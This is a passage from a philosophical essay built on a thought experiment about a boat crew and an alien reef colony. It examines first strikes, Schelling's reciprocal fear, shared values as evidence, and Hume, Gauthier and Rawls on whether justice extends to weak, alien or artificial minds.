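If *L* and *M* are equal, *p* must be more than one half for striking to have a lower expected harm than waiting. Suppose that each is 100 units and that *p* is 14 per cent, as it would be if the colony had convinced the crew of its friendliness by giving up a feeding site to free a diver. The expected harm is then 14 units from waiting and 86 from striking. If three divers were in danger, *L* would be 300 and the threshold would fall to 25 per cent. But many people think it is worse to kill an innocent person than to fail to prevent a death. If it is twice as bad, *M* is 200, and with one diver in danger *p* must be above two thirds.

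The formula also assumes that killing a hostile colony does no wrong, which is true only if the colony is liable. If it is hostile but cannot understand what it is doing, killing it might be as bad as killing an innocent mind. The expected badness of striking would then be 100 whatever the value of *p*, while that of waiting would be 100 only if the colony were certain to attack. The crew would never do better by striking, though the diver might still have a special permission to save herself. A colony that wants divers dead but has not acted on this may not be liable either, since McMahan concludes that people become liable only by causing an unjust threat. A first strike is therefore harder to justify than defence against an attack that has already begun.

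Suppose the crew have a third option, in which the diver pulls a folding cage down around herself and waits for the boat to haul her up. This loses 5 units in work and equipment but removes nine tenths of the danger if the colony is hostile, so the expected loss is 5 + 10*p*.

| Probability of hostility | Wait | Use the cage | Strike first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 3 | 5.3 | 97 |
| 20 per cent | 20 | 7 | 80 |
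| 60 per cent | 60 | 11 | 40 |
| 90 per cent | 90 | 14 | 10 |

With the cage available, striking first is the best choice only if *p* is above about 86 per cent; without it, the threshold is 50. At 60 per cent, someone who considered only waiting and striking would kill the colony, although the cage would be far better. These figures illustrate the necessity condition. A stronger cage, or one with fewer drawbacks, would raise the threshold further, and if the cage had no drawbacks and never failed, there would be no case for striking. Retreat has the same effect if the crew can leave the bay safely.

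The cage also has an advantage that the table leaves out. An explosion might convince any other colonies in the bay that the crew were dangerous, but the calculation treats *p* as unaffected by the crew's actions.

### Reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how one side's fear can make the other side dangerous. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot. Each man has a reason to fire first, and that reason becomes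 stronger when he knows the other has one too.

Schelling was thinking mainly of the United States and the Soviet Union. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Suppose *h* is 0.5, so both sides prefer peace even to a successful attack. Suppose also that each side has some probability of attacking anyway, through malice, madness or a mistake. If that probability is 20 per cent for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack, although each would have preferred peace.

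A side should attack if the probability that the other will attack anyway is above the tipping point, 1 − *h*. This is 50 per cent when *h* is 0.5 and 10 per cent when *h* is 0.9, so a large advantage from surprise makes even a small suspicion dangerous. If just one side is unreliable, both will attack, because the other will try to forestall it and the unreliable side will foresee this.

Schelling found that fear does not build up between rational players who both know these figures. Either the original danger is great enough to make someone attack, or it is not, and both can see that they have nothing more to fear. The spiral appears when people act from nerves. The householder sees the burglar's hand shake and becomes more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar and makes his hand shake more. The spiral can also appear when careful people rely on imperfect warnings. An air force that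 fears attack will set its alarm to go off on weaker evidence, so it is more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and launch its own planes. The other side then has more to fear and makes its own alarm more sensitive.

The crew and the colony know too little about each other to benefit from Schelling's reassuring result. If the captain tells the divers to cut any branch that moves, they will cut some harmless ones. The colony may then start reaching for divers as soon as it senses them, which will seem to prove the captain right. Each side would be defending itself, though perhaps neither meant any harm at first.

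Schelling's remedy is to make it visibly harder for you to launch a surprise attack, even at your own expense. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who put separate padlocks on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. The crew could approach slowly with a lamp on, always by the same route, and leave the explosive on the ship. This works only if the colony can notice the difference, and the crew should not give up a defence they would need if they turned out to be wrong. But if the crew's weapons are what makes the colony dangerous, necessity may require the crew to try the milder method of putting some of those weapons away.

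### Raman and varelse

In Orson Scott Card's novel *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), people classify strangers by how foreign they are. *What was the Philosophy from the Ender's Game series*, a discussion on a question-and-answer site, quotes the passage in which a student recites the four classes:

- An *utlanning* is a human from another city or country of our own world.
- A *framling* is a human from another world.
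- A *raman* belongs to another species, but we recognise it as human.
- A *varelse* is so alien that no conversation with it is possible. It may be intelligent and self-aware, but we cannot tell.

Her teacher, Andrew Wiggin, adds the *djur*, the dire beast that comes in the night. He asks his students to imagine that beasts have torn apart one of their neighbours and are returning, and that they have the only gun in the village. He then asks whether they would stop to consider if the beasts also had a right to live.

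The classification comes from a philosopher who writes as Demosthenes. In the chapter Macmillan published as an excerpt, Demosthenes holds that whether a stranger is raman or varelse depends on the judge, not the stranger, and that when we call a species raman, we are the ones who have become morally mature.

This is partly right. In Card's earlier *Ender's Game*, humans destroy insect-like aliens in a war. People had thought of the aliens as varelse, but changed their minds after reading the aliens' side of the story in a book. The aliens were dead by then, so only the humans' understanding could have changed. Later in the series, according to the Ender's Game Wiki, some humans wonder whether their own species is raman or varelse.

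Demosthenes is right that we may fail to recognise a mind we could talk to, but would be wrong to claim that conversation depends on us alone, because the creature's own capacities matter too. Becoming more mature would not let us hold a conversation with a tiger, and Treadwell's belief in his friendship with the bears did not make them safe. The crew should also separate two questions that the four classes combine, whether they can understand the colony and whether it is dangerous, since a raman may be a murderer and a varelse may be a harmless animal that filters seawater.

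### Whether silence permits war

In *Ender's Game*, an officer named Graff argues that humans and the aliens are at war because they cannot talk to each other. SparkNotes reproduces the exchange. If the other side cannot tell you its story, Graff says, you can never be sure it is not trying to kill you. As an argument for striking first, this would run:

1. We cannot communicate with them.
2. If we cannot communicate with them, we cannot be sure that they do not mean to kill us.
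3. If we cannot be sure of that, we may make war on them.
4. So we may make war on them.

Premise 1 often means only that nobody has found the right method yet. Carlsmith describes a scene in the film *Arrival* in which scientists cannot reproduce the aliens' deep sounds. At the next meeting, the scientists bring a whiteboard with "human" written on it, and one alien answers by spraying a pattern of ink.

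Premise 2 is true, but it is also true of beings we can talk to, since they may lie. The mistake is in premise 3. If we are unsure that the colony is peaceful, we know only that *p* is above zero, but striking first is justified only if *p* is above one half in the simplest case, and far higher when the crew can use a cage. The premise would also let the aliens attack us, since they cannot be sure about us either. If both sides accepted it, they would create Schelling's problem for themselves.

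Graff could reply that the stakes are much higher than a diver's life. If humanity might die out, *L* is enormous, and even a small *p* could seem to justify a strike. But if the strike would exterminate the aliens, *M* is enormous too. If the two losses are equally bad, the threshold is again one half.

Graff's better argument is that the aliens attacked first. When Ender asks what would happen if humans left them alone, Graff answers that the aliens came to Earth and could have stayed away. Their attack, rather than their silence, is the evidence of hostility. Ender objects that they may not have known humans were intelligent. If he is right, the invaders may have been innocent threats. Humans would still have been justified in fighting off the invasion, but they would have had much less reason to expect another one once the aliens learned the truth, and no reason to punish them.

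Whether we may use defensive force against a mind depends on the danger it poses, not on whether it can talk to us. You may defend yourself against a man who is about to stab you even if he explains why in perfect English. A silent reef that has never touched anyone gives you no reason to attack it. The villagers in Andrew's story may shoot because the beasts have killed before and are coming back, and they could do the same if the beasts could talk.

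Being unable to communicate can still affect whether force is necessary. If someone cannot understand you, you cannot warn him, arrange a truce or accept his surrender, so you may have to use force sooner. You can still retreat, put up a barrier or make the same signal whenever he comes too close until he learns what it means. Keeping quiet yourself makes matters worse. In *Speaker for the Dead*, the government fears repeating an earlier extermination, so it forbids researchers to tell a newly discovered species anything about humans. One of the aliens, Rooter, complains that the humans study his people but never let them past the fence. A crew that hides everything about itself can hardly treat the colony's failure to understand it as a sign of hostility.

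If the branches seize the diver, she may cut the ones holding her. Her crewmate may not set off the explosive while the cutter might still free her. Once she is back on the boat, neither of them may use force against the colony for that attack. They may keep out of the bay, and carry a better shield if they have to go back.

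## What it means to share values and what sharing is evidence of

A few months after the diver gets free, the crew notice a pattern in the colony's light. Whenever a large fish or a probe drifts towards the buds, the nearest branches flash the same short sequence and close up around the buds. The crew translate the sequence as "protect the young". Several of them have children, and they are relieved that the colony seems to care about something they care about too. Whether they should be relieved depends on what they share with the colony and what that is evidence of.

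### Goals, norms and concern

People use "shared values" for shared goals, shared norms and mutual concern, but two minds can have any one of these without the others. They have *shared goals* when they want the same state of the world, like two doctors who want an epidemic to end. They have *shared norms* when they accept the same limits on how they may treat each other, whatever else they want. They have *mutual concern* when each cares how the other fares.

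Two people can want the same thing without sharing a goal. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant mocks the confusion between the two with a pledge that Francis I of France supposedly gave to the emperor Charles V. Whatever my brother Charles wants, Francis declared, I want too. Both wanted Milan, but each wanted it for himself, so they had no common goal and fought over it. Kant was arguing against people who thought that the desire for happiness could be a law for everyone because everyone has it. He replied that each person wants his own happiness, and that such a law would produce the extreme opposite of harmony.

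In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith gives the example of two complete egoists. Bob wants good things for Bob, and Sally wants good things for Sally. You could describe their values in the same words if you left out the names, but they would still compete for the last seat in a lifeboat.

The crew's translation has the same problem, because it leaves open whose young the colony wants to protect. If the colony wants its own buds to be safe and the crew want their own children to be safe, they agree only as the two kings did. The crew have also watched the colony dissolve most of its buds at the end of a season, so it may protect them only for its own use, as a shepherd protects lambs he will later slaughter.

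Even a goal that two minds really share need not protect either of them. Suppose the crew and the colony both want these particular buds to survive the winter. They might work together very well, but if the buds were starving, the colony might feed the diver to them, and this would still serve the shared goal. A peace that depends on such agreement may also end when someone's tastes change. Kant thought agreement of this kind was a matter of luck, and wrote that even if all rational beings enjoyed exactly the same things, their unanimity would be contingent.

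Norms are different because people can follow them regardless of what they want. In one of Kant's examples, a man is holding money for someone who has died and left no record of it. He would like to keep it, but if everyone were allowed to deny a deposit that nobody could prove, nobody would make deposits. Someone who accepts this norm will give the money to the heirs even if he dislikes them and everything they plan to spend it on. Similarly, two peoples who worship different gods and want each other's temples empty can keep the same truce for generations.

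But the truce has to cover the other side. Darwin observed in *The Descent of Man* that animals' social feelings extend only to members of the same group, not to their whole species. If the colony never lets one branch injure another but has no rule about divers, its norm is much like ours but isn't one it shares with the crew. The two sides must also count the same acts as breaches. If the crew think the truce permits bright lamps but the colony experiences a bright lamp as a blow, each will soon believe the other has cheated.

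Sometimes one side could also gain by breaking the truce. It may hold back out of conscience, or because it knows the other side can retaliate. Carlsmith thinks that people live together peacefully partly because of checks and balances and hard limits on anyone's power, though he agrees that shared norms also help.

Mutual concern can achieve more than shared goals or norms, since someone who cares how you fare will look out for dangers that no rule mentions. But her concern can harm you if she doesn't know what is good for you, like a diver who lifts a branch into the air to save it, or if she accepts no limits, like the Superhappies. Shared norms are probably the best basis for peace between strangers, because they require the least knowledge of the other side and the least agreement about anything else.

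### Evidence and reasons

Suppose a mother hires a babysitter because they go to the same church. If she believes that churchgoers are usually honest, the shared faith is *evidence* of the babysitter's honesty, and it should stop counting for much once she learns that the babysitter stole from the last three families. If she instead believes that she ought to favour members of her own church, the shared faith is itself a *reason* to hire the babysitter. It is still a reason after she learns of the thefts, though they may outweigh it.

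The crew could find out which role the colony's values play for them by imagining two colonies that they know are equally safe, equally sentient and equally good at keeping agreements. One looks after its young, and the other spends its time sorting shells by colour. If the crew still think they should treat the first colony better, they are taking the shared value as a reason in its own right, and whether they may do so is a question about partiality. If the preference disappears, the value mattered to them only as a sign of something else.

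Shared values may be good evidence that a creature is trustworthy but poor evidence that its mind is like ours, or the reverse. Darwin found parental affection, "or some feeling which replaces it", even in starfish and spiders. Natural selection tends to produce care for the young in any creature whose young need it, so finding such care on the reef is weak evidence that the colony thinks or feels as the crew do. Jokes would be much stronger evidence of that, but the colony might still be treacherous, since some funny people are.

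### What the signal is worth

The crew can estimate how much the pattern should reassure them. Call contact safe if a diver who swims near the buds will come back unharmed. Suppose that before they saw the pattern, the crew thought there was a 40 per cent chance that contact was safe. Suppose also that a safe colony would produce the pattern 60 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one only 10 per cent of the time. Then:

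- The chance that the colony is safe and produces the pattern is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- The chance that it is unsafe and produces the pattern is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

The crew have seen the pattern, so they can ignore the cases in which the colony does not produce it. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.30. Those in which the colony is safe account for 0.24 of that 0.30, or 80 per cent. Seeing the pattern has doubled the probability that contact is safe.

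This result depends heavily on the figure of 10 per cent, which the crew have very little basis for. If they keep everything else the same and change that figure, they get these results:

| How often an unsafe colony would produce the pattern | Probability that contact is safe, given the pattern |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
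| 80 per cent | 33 per cent |

At 60 per cent, the pattern is no better evidence of shared values than the welcome, which a hostile colony would also give. Above 60 per cent, the pattern is evidence against shared values.

The figure could be high because the pattern is a lure, or because the colony is sincere. It may want its young to be safe and kill whatever comes near them, including the diver, as a mother bear might. The crew are more likely to overlook this second danger because they are parents themselves and the colony's motive seems familiar.

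A better test is whether the colony protects anybody else's young. The crew could tow a small probe behind a large one and wait for a big fish to approach it. If the colony flashed the pattern and drove the fish away, it might be following a rule that covered the crew's children as well as its own buds. A colony that cared only about its own buds would be unlikely to do this. Even if the crew then returned to 80 per cent, the diver should still take her folding cage, because it was the best choice when the chance of hostility was 20 per cent.

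### How much agreement to expect

The crew's initial 40 per cent was a guess that partly reflected how likely they thought an unknown mind was to have values like theirs. Darwin gives some reason for hope. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as ours. It would remember giving in to some brief impulse, such as hunger, at the expense of a more lasting social instinct, and the memory would make it miserable.

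But he did not think every such animal would have *our* conscience. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, The Times condemned Darwin's theory for undermining social order. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe complained that it turned the principles of duty upside down, and predicted that its triumph would end human virtue. Darwin replied that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. This explains why bees kill their brothers, but it doesn't show that they ought to.

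The philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a better objection. He was sure that a superior bee would want a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin doubted this because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. His answer shows that intelligent creatures can keep a cruel custom for a long time, but not that they would still approve of it after careful thought. After examining the killings, Sidgwick's bee might reject them or find them holy.

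In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street uses similar examples to argue against *realism* about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. She lists judgements that people accept in very different cultures: that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that we should repay kindness, and that we should shun or punish people who do deliberate harm. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, men would often feel called on to kill children who were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only when it was useful to the community. In either case, our considered moral views would probably have been very different too.

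A realist then has to explain how natural selection is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led our values to match that truth. If the realist says instead that selection favoured ancestors who could see the truth, that is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. Ancestors who returned favours had more surviving children because returning favours brought them help, and this explanation doesn't need the further claim that they were right to return them.

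The realist might answer that we have since corrected our values by reflecting on them. But Street points out that we can only test some of our values against others. If selection has distorted most of them, we are using distorted values to correct distorted values. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. If she is right, the crew have no reason to expect that the colony would come to agree with them if it thought for long enough.

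Selection might still produce some agreement, though not always the kind that would help the crew. The colony may well share the first two judgements on Street's list, but these concern a creature's own survival and children, so two sides could accept them and still fight, like the two kings. A rule about repaying kindness would help the crew much more. But selection favours such a rule only in creatures that have others to deal with, and a colony that has always been alone in its bay may never have acquired it.

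The philosopher Derek Parfit expected much more agreement than this. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that there are objective truths about what matters and that we can recognise some of them. He also claimed that people would mostly agree about them if everyone knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was free from distorting influences. He thought he needed this claim because, if many others could not see these truths even in those conditions, we would have to believe that only we could. "How could we be so special?" he asked (quoted in Chappell 2012, *Knowing What Matters*).

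Parfit therefore had to deny that there is much *fundamental* disagreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines this as disagreement that would persist even if everyone involved were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Many human disagreements are not fundamental. If two people disagree about a war because one of them has believed a false report, they may agree once she learns the truth. But Chappell asks us to imagine aliens who think that suffering is good in itself. They make no mistakes in their reasoning, and they find it bizarre that we deny something that seems so obvious to them.

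Chappell is a realist too, but he thinks Parfit claimed more than he needed to, because pain can be bad even if these aliens never come to see it. Street compares the realist to someone who insists, without evidence, that she has won the New York lottery. Chappell replies that every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, but possible moralities are not all equally likely to be true. He thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad than that it is good. This reply may justify keeping our belief about pain, but it does not help the crew predict what the colony believes. The aliens could defend their view in the same way.

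Chappell recommends predicting another species' values from how it lives. He thinks sympathy is more likely in social animals that gain a lot from cooperation, form lasting pairs and put a great deal into raising their young. By this standard, a species that produces several hundred buds, hardly any of which survive, is less likely to feel sympathy.

Suppose the crew eventually understand the colony, and it is rational and well informed but sees nothing wrong with pain. Chappell thinks this should trouble them no more than an imaginary colony with the same view would. If the colony simply starts from different assumptions, its disagreement is no evidence that the crew have made a mistake in their reasoning. This differs from a disagreement between two thermometers, which is a reason to check them because one is probably faulty. Parfit replied in a later volume that actual disagreement is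 a much stronger challenge than possible disagreement. In the blog post *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell complains that Parfit merely asserted this, and invites readers to supply an argument.

One reader, Angra, argues that if advanced aliens really disagreed with us, this would be evidence that evolution does not generally give intelligent species the right starting points, so we should be less confident that it gave them to us. Chappell replies that, on this view, disagreement with a creature that came into existence by a quantum fluke would not matter. Angra reasonably accepts this, because such a creature would be no evidence about evolution. A single colony would not be much evidence either, and the crew would first have to make sure they had translated "pain" correctly.

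### Whether small differences matter

Yudkowsky argues that differences in values much smaller than those between us and bees or lions could be disastrous. His *fragility thesis*, which Carlsmith discusses, is that any future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". A powerful mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. If it instead did not care about contact with reality, it might put everyone into machines that gave them pleasant illusions. If it did not care about consciousness, it might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

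Two sets of values can agree in ordinary cases and disagree in extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. From Balboa Park to West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, a utilitarian and a religious believer will both tell you to give to charity. But if each could rearrange the universe, the utilitarian might fill it with rats on heroin, while the believer might have us all sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

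Yudkowsky's examples do not quite show that *small* differences in values are disastrous. As the researcher Katja Grace points out, they are rather specific ways of being slightly different. Leaving out consciousness is not a small change, even if it is only one of many things we value. It is also hard to believe that the Superhappies' world contains almost nothing of worth, since it is full of people who enjoy their lives and love each other.

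Carlsmith's main reply is that if the argument works at all, it works against other humans too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetitions of the same bliss, or with life inside an experience machine. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But at the extreme, the first group wants a universe full of bliss and the second wants an empty one. By the same reasoning, you could not even trust yourself, because you might read a book or fall in love and never have exactly the same values again.

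Yudkowsky's defenders could say that human values would converge if people reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He does not conclude that other people are as bad as Clippy, and he thinks many of them would make a far better future than one full of paperclips. He objects to the test, which judges an agent's values by what would happen if that agent took control of everything, worked its values into a single consistent goal and pursued that goal as hard as possible. Hardly anyone would pass, and human societies have never depended on anyone passing. You can live happily next door to someone whose ideal universe would appal you, because she won't have the power to create it.

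How much a difference in values matters therefore depends on how much power each side has. If the colony likes its water slightly warmer than the crew would choose, this hardly matters while the colony lives in one bay, but it would matter a great deal if the crew gave it machines that could heat the whole ocean. The colony has more reason to worry about the crew, who arrived in a spaceship and have an explosive that could kill it.

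Carlsmith thinks that preventing any one agent from taking over is not enough. If all the powerful agents were indifferent to us, they would probably treat us badly even if none of them ruled the others. A reader of the essay accepts this, but denies that every powerful newcomer with different values makes our situation worse. If that were true, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, since it adds people who do not share our exact values. The reader doubts that any of us would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion.

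This is a good objection, and it supports the view that shared norms matter more than shared goals, because most of those billions want different things and still leave each other alone. But human newcomers arrive as babies and learn our norms as they grow up. The reader accepts that things could go very badly if newcomers were warlike, outside our culture or naturally inclined to side with one another against us. The colony is outside our culture, and the crew do not yet know whether it is warlike.

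## Whether justice requires shared values

By the next spring, the crew and the colony have a routine. Only one channel leads into the bay. The crew take their boat through it at high tide, when the colony keeps its branches clear, and stay out at low tide, when the colony spreads across the channel to feed. The two sides have never discussed this. Then the captain wants to use the channel at low tide too, which would save an hour's sailing but break some branches.

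If the colony can feel the damage, sailing through would be unkind. It would also be *unjust* if the colony has a claim to its half of the day. Some philosophers hold that a being can have claims of justice against people only if it can resist them, bargain with them, or exchange reasons with them. If these philosophers are right, sailing through might do the colony no injustice, even if the captain has good reason to spare it pain.

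### Creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" but not justice. They could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

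Hume reached this conclusion from his view that the rules of justice, which cover property and promises, exist because they are useful to us. They would be useless if everything were so plentiful that nobody had to share, and they are useless to a side that can take what it wants. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, finds this requirement of roughly equal power implicit in Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*.

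The requirement concerns power, not values. Even if the weak creatures loved their children, kept their word and agreed with us about everything, we would still owe them only gentleness. A species as strong as ours could find our way of life disgusting and still meet the requirement. Each side would need only to see that restraint is in its interest as long as the other side is restrained too. In another of Hume's examples, two men row a boat in time without having promised each other anything. The crew and the colony share the channel in much the same way.

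It is hard to believe that power matters this much. *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes our dealings with the weak creatures in social terms, such as command, obedience and possession, but denies that they amount to society. A creature that can obey an order and hand over its belongings could presumably keep an agreement too. It lacks only a way to make us keep ours. On Hume's view, a diver in the water perhaps owes the colony justice, because it can seize him or her. But if the captain can use her explosive to destroy the colony without risk, she owes it no justice.

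Hume saw that people might abuse the idea, and wrote that Europeans' superiority over the American Indians had tempted them to think they were in this position and to abandon all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He could object that the Europeans exaggerated their superiority and that they were cruel. But on his account, if the gap in power had been wide enough, they could have taken the Indians' land without injustice, provided they did it without cruelty.

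One could defend him by saying he used "justice" narrowly, for rules about property and promises, and that the duty of gentleness might forbid nearly everything we would call unjust. A gentle captain might leave the branches alone, but she would decide what counted as gentle. The Superhappies were being gentle by their own standards when they proposed to take away human pain.

### Bargaining with the weak

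David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to derive morality from self-interest. He argued that rational people would accept limits on their behaviour if everyone who accepted them gained by it. His rule for dividing the gain is to measure what each side gives up as a fraction of the most it could have hoped for, and choose the division that makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. Suppose the colony can filter the crew's drinking water and the crew can give it scrap metal in return. If this trade produces a gain of 20 units that they can split as they like, each should get 10 under Gauthier's rule.

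The two sides don't have to like each other's aims. But Gauthier thought that each must be disposed to keep its bargains with others who keep theirs, and that others must be able to detect this disposition. So his view requires a shared norm, though only a thin one. It doesn't require the colony to expressly agree to anything. Eggers stresses in *A challenge to contractarianism* that the agreement is purely hypothetical, so a being's inability to give express consent does not exclude it.

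Contractarian theory excludes beings that have too little to offer. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, quotes Gauthier's remark that people who lower a society's average level of well-being are "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory". Gauthier was thinking of people with severe disabilities, who may need more from others than they can ever produce, and he admitted that nobody likes to face this.

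A weak being that has something to offer may not be safe either. Suppose the crew could fence in the colony and make it filter their water for nothing, at a loss of 3 units. They would gain 17 units instead of the 10 they would get from a fair bargain. Force leaves the stronger side better off whenever it loses less by using force than it would give up to the weaker side in a fair bargain. If the colony became dangerous enough to raise that loss above 10 units, the crew would do better to bargain, and the colony's moral position would improve as a result.

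Gauthier tried to prevent this by ruling that nobody may bring to the bargain anything gained by making the other side worse off. He argued that people who are coerced into an arrangement have no reason to keep to it willingly. That is a good reason for restraint if the crew need willing partners, but they don't if the fence works. His defenders can say that he wanted to explain only the part of morality that even an egoist must accept, and that sympathy can supply the rest. In that case his theory offers little guidance on meetings between very unequal minds.

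### Rawls's two moral powers

John Rawls also used the idea of an agreement, but he built fairness into it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own class, sex, wealth or talents. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he held that, in questions of political justice, someone is a full and equal member of society if and only if she has two *moral powers*. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes her life worthwhile.

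In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) explain why Rawls requires both a sense of justice and a conception of the good. A being with only a sense of justice would have no aims for others to help or hinder, so nobody would need to justify anything to it. A being with only a conception of the good would want things from others but see no reason to respect their claims.

Only the sense of justice is a shared norm, and it is a general capacity, so the colony would not have to accept the particular principles that Rawls defended. People can hold any conception of the good, as long as they pursue it on fair terms. Rawls imagined a clever man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and concluded that counting grass is this man's good. That man and a woman who stacks paperclips could be equal citizens, but a Babyeater could be one only if it gave up eating children who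 had not agreed to be eaten.

A sense of justice requires more than keeping the rules. Rawls contrasted it with a *modus vivendi*, in which each side keeps the rules while this suits it but is ready to break them when the balance of power changes. Perhaps the colony moves out of the channel only because the propeller hurts. To test this, the crew could stop the engine and wait at the entrance at high tide, when the colony could keep feeding without being cut. If the colony still moved aside, that would be some evidence that it is committed to sharing the channel, though it might only be habit.

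People have a sense of justice in different degrees, but Rawls thought everyone above a minimum has it equally for political purposes, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside. Children qualify because they can develop it. He thought animals do not qualify, and that we therefore owe them "compassion and humanity" but not justice.

### Persons who feel nothing

Rawls never said that a person must be able to feel anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that on his account she need not:

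1. For political purposes, a person is a being with both moral powers.
2. Understanding and applying principles are intellectual skills. Acting from them requires a commitment that lasts when breaking them would pay. None of this requires feeling.
3. Having a conception of the good requires stable aims and attachments, the ability to revise them and a disposition to be guided by them. This does not require feeling either.
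4. So a being that feels nothing could be a person.

They are concerned with artificial minds. They don't believe any current AI system has the two powers, because language models are still too inconsistent, but they think designers may soon be able to build one that does.

Critics of premise 3, including Singer's defenders, will object that nothing can be good *for* a being without feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that an artist who is devoted to her work, and does not care whether it makes her happy, plainly has a conception of the good. An AI system devoted to science could likewise use money, legal rights and a free choice of occupation, which are among the things Rawls wanted society to distribute fairly. Rawls also denied that a citizen's claims carry more weight because she feels strongly about them.

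Howells-Whitaker and Lazar support this with a story about unfeeling systems that have worked beside humans for years and scrupulously followed the rules. When everyone's output is to be shared, the humans tell the systems, "you may put in but you cannot take out", because the systems have no experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that these are not terms of cooperation at all. In a further example, an upgrade gives such a system the faint sentience of a shrimp and changes nothing else. If persons had to be sentient, the upgrade would turn something with the moral status of a chair into a full citizen, which they find wildly disproportionate.

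A *sentientist*, who grounds moral status in the capacity for feeling, can answer that the story of the unpaid workers relies on an assumption that needs to be proved, since withholding a share is unfair only if there is someone to treat unfairly. We do not rob a solar panel when we take its power and give it nothing in return. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would point out that a solar panel cannot propose terms or keep to them. The sentientist can agree and still say that cheating is wrong because the victim loses something that matters to her, not because she can negotiate.

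The shrimp example is not decisive either. If a being already meets one of two conditions for a status, a small change that satisfies the other will always make a large difference. The moral powers raise the same puzzle, since an AI system that became slightly more constant might cross the minimum and become a citizen. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that this minimum at least marks whether a being can take part in fair cooperation, whereas sentience adds nothing to its ability to do so.

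Their better argument is that Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could accept whatever their religion or philosophy, and citizens will not agree about consciousness. But a conception that leaves out sentience would require people who think an unfeeling machine has no claims to share their income and elections with it. Rawlsians can reply that they promise only that the reasons will be neutral, not that everyone will welcome the results equally. A sentientist may still doubt that the reason is neutral, because she thinks a machine's ability to cooperate is a reason to trade with it but not to give it a vote.

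Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see four ways to respond to the possibility of artificial persons:

- *Revise* Rawls's conception by adding a sentience requirement.
- *Reject* it in favour of a theory that takes sides on what persons really are.
- *Extend* it, and give artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans, with small adjustments.
- *Rethink* what persons owe one another when they are radically different in kind.

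They think revising the conception would make citizenship depend on inspecting people's inner lives. If sentience came in degrees, so might citizenship, and a human who felt pleasure and pain only faintly would then count for less than her neighbours. Rejecting the conception means giving up on principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, although Lazar himself briefly defended this option in 2023.

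Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour rethinking our principles over extending them, because those principles assume beings like us. An artificial person might copy itself a thousand times before an election and merge the copies afterwards, so "one person, one vote" would have no clear meaning. It might also be so powerful, and need so little, that it had no reason to cooperate with us. This brings back Hume's problem, with humans as the weak creatures. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar insist that artificial persons would have claims on us despite such differences. If so, we should have claims on them too, but that would not give them a selfish reason to respect our claims.

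Rethinking also suits the case of the reef. If the colony has both moral powers, the captain owes it fair terms for using the channel, even if breaking its branches causes it no pain. But those terms need not resemble the ones she would offer another captain, because the colony, unlike a captain, feeds in the channel with its own body.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

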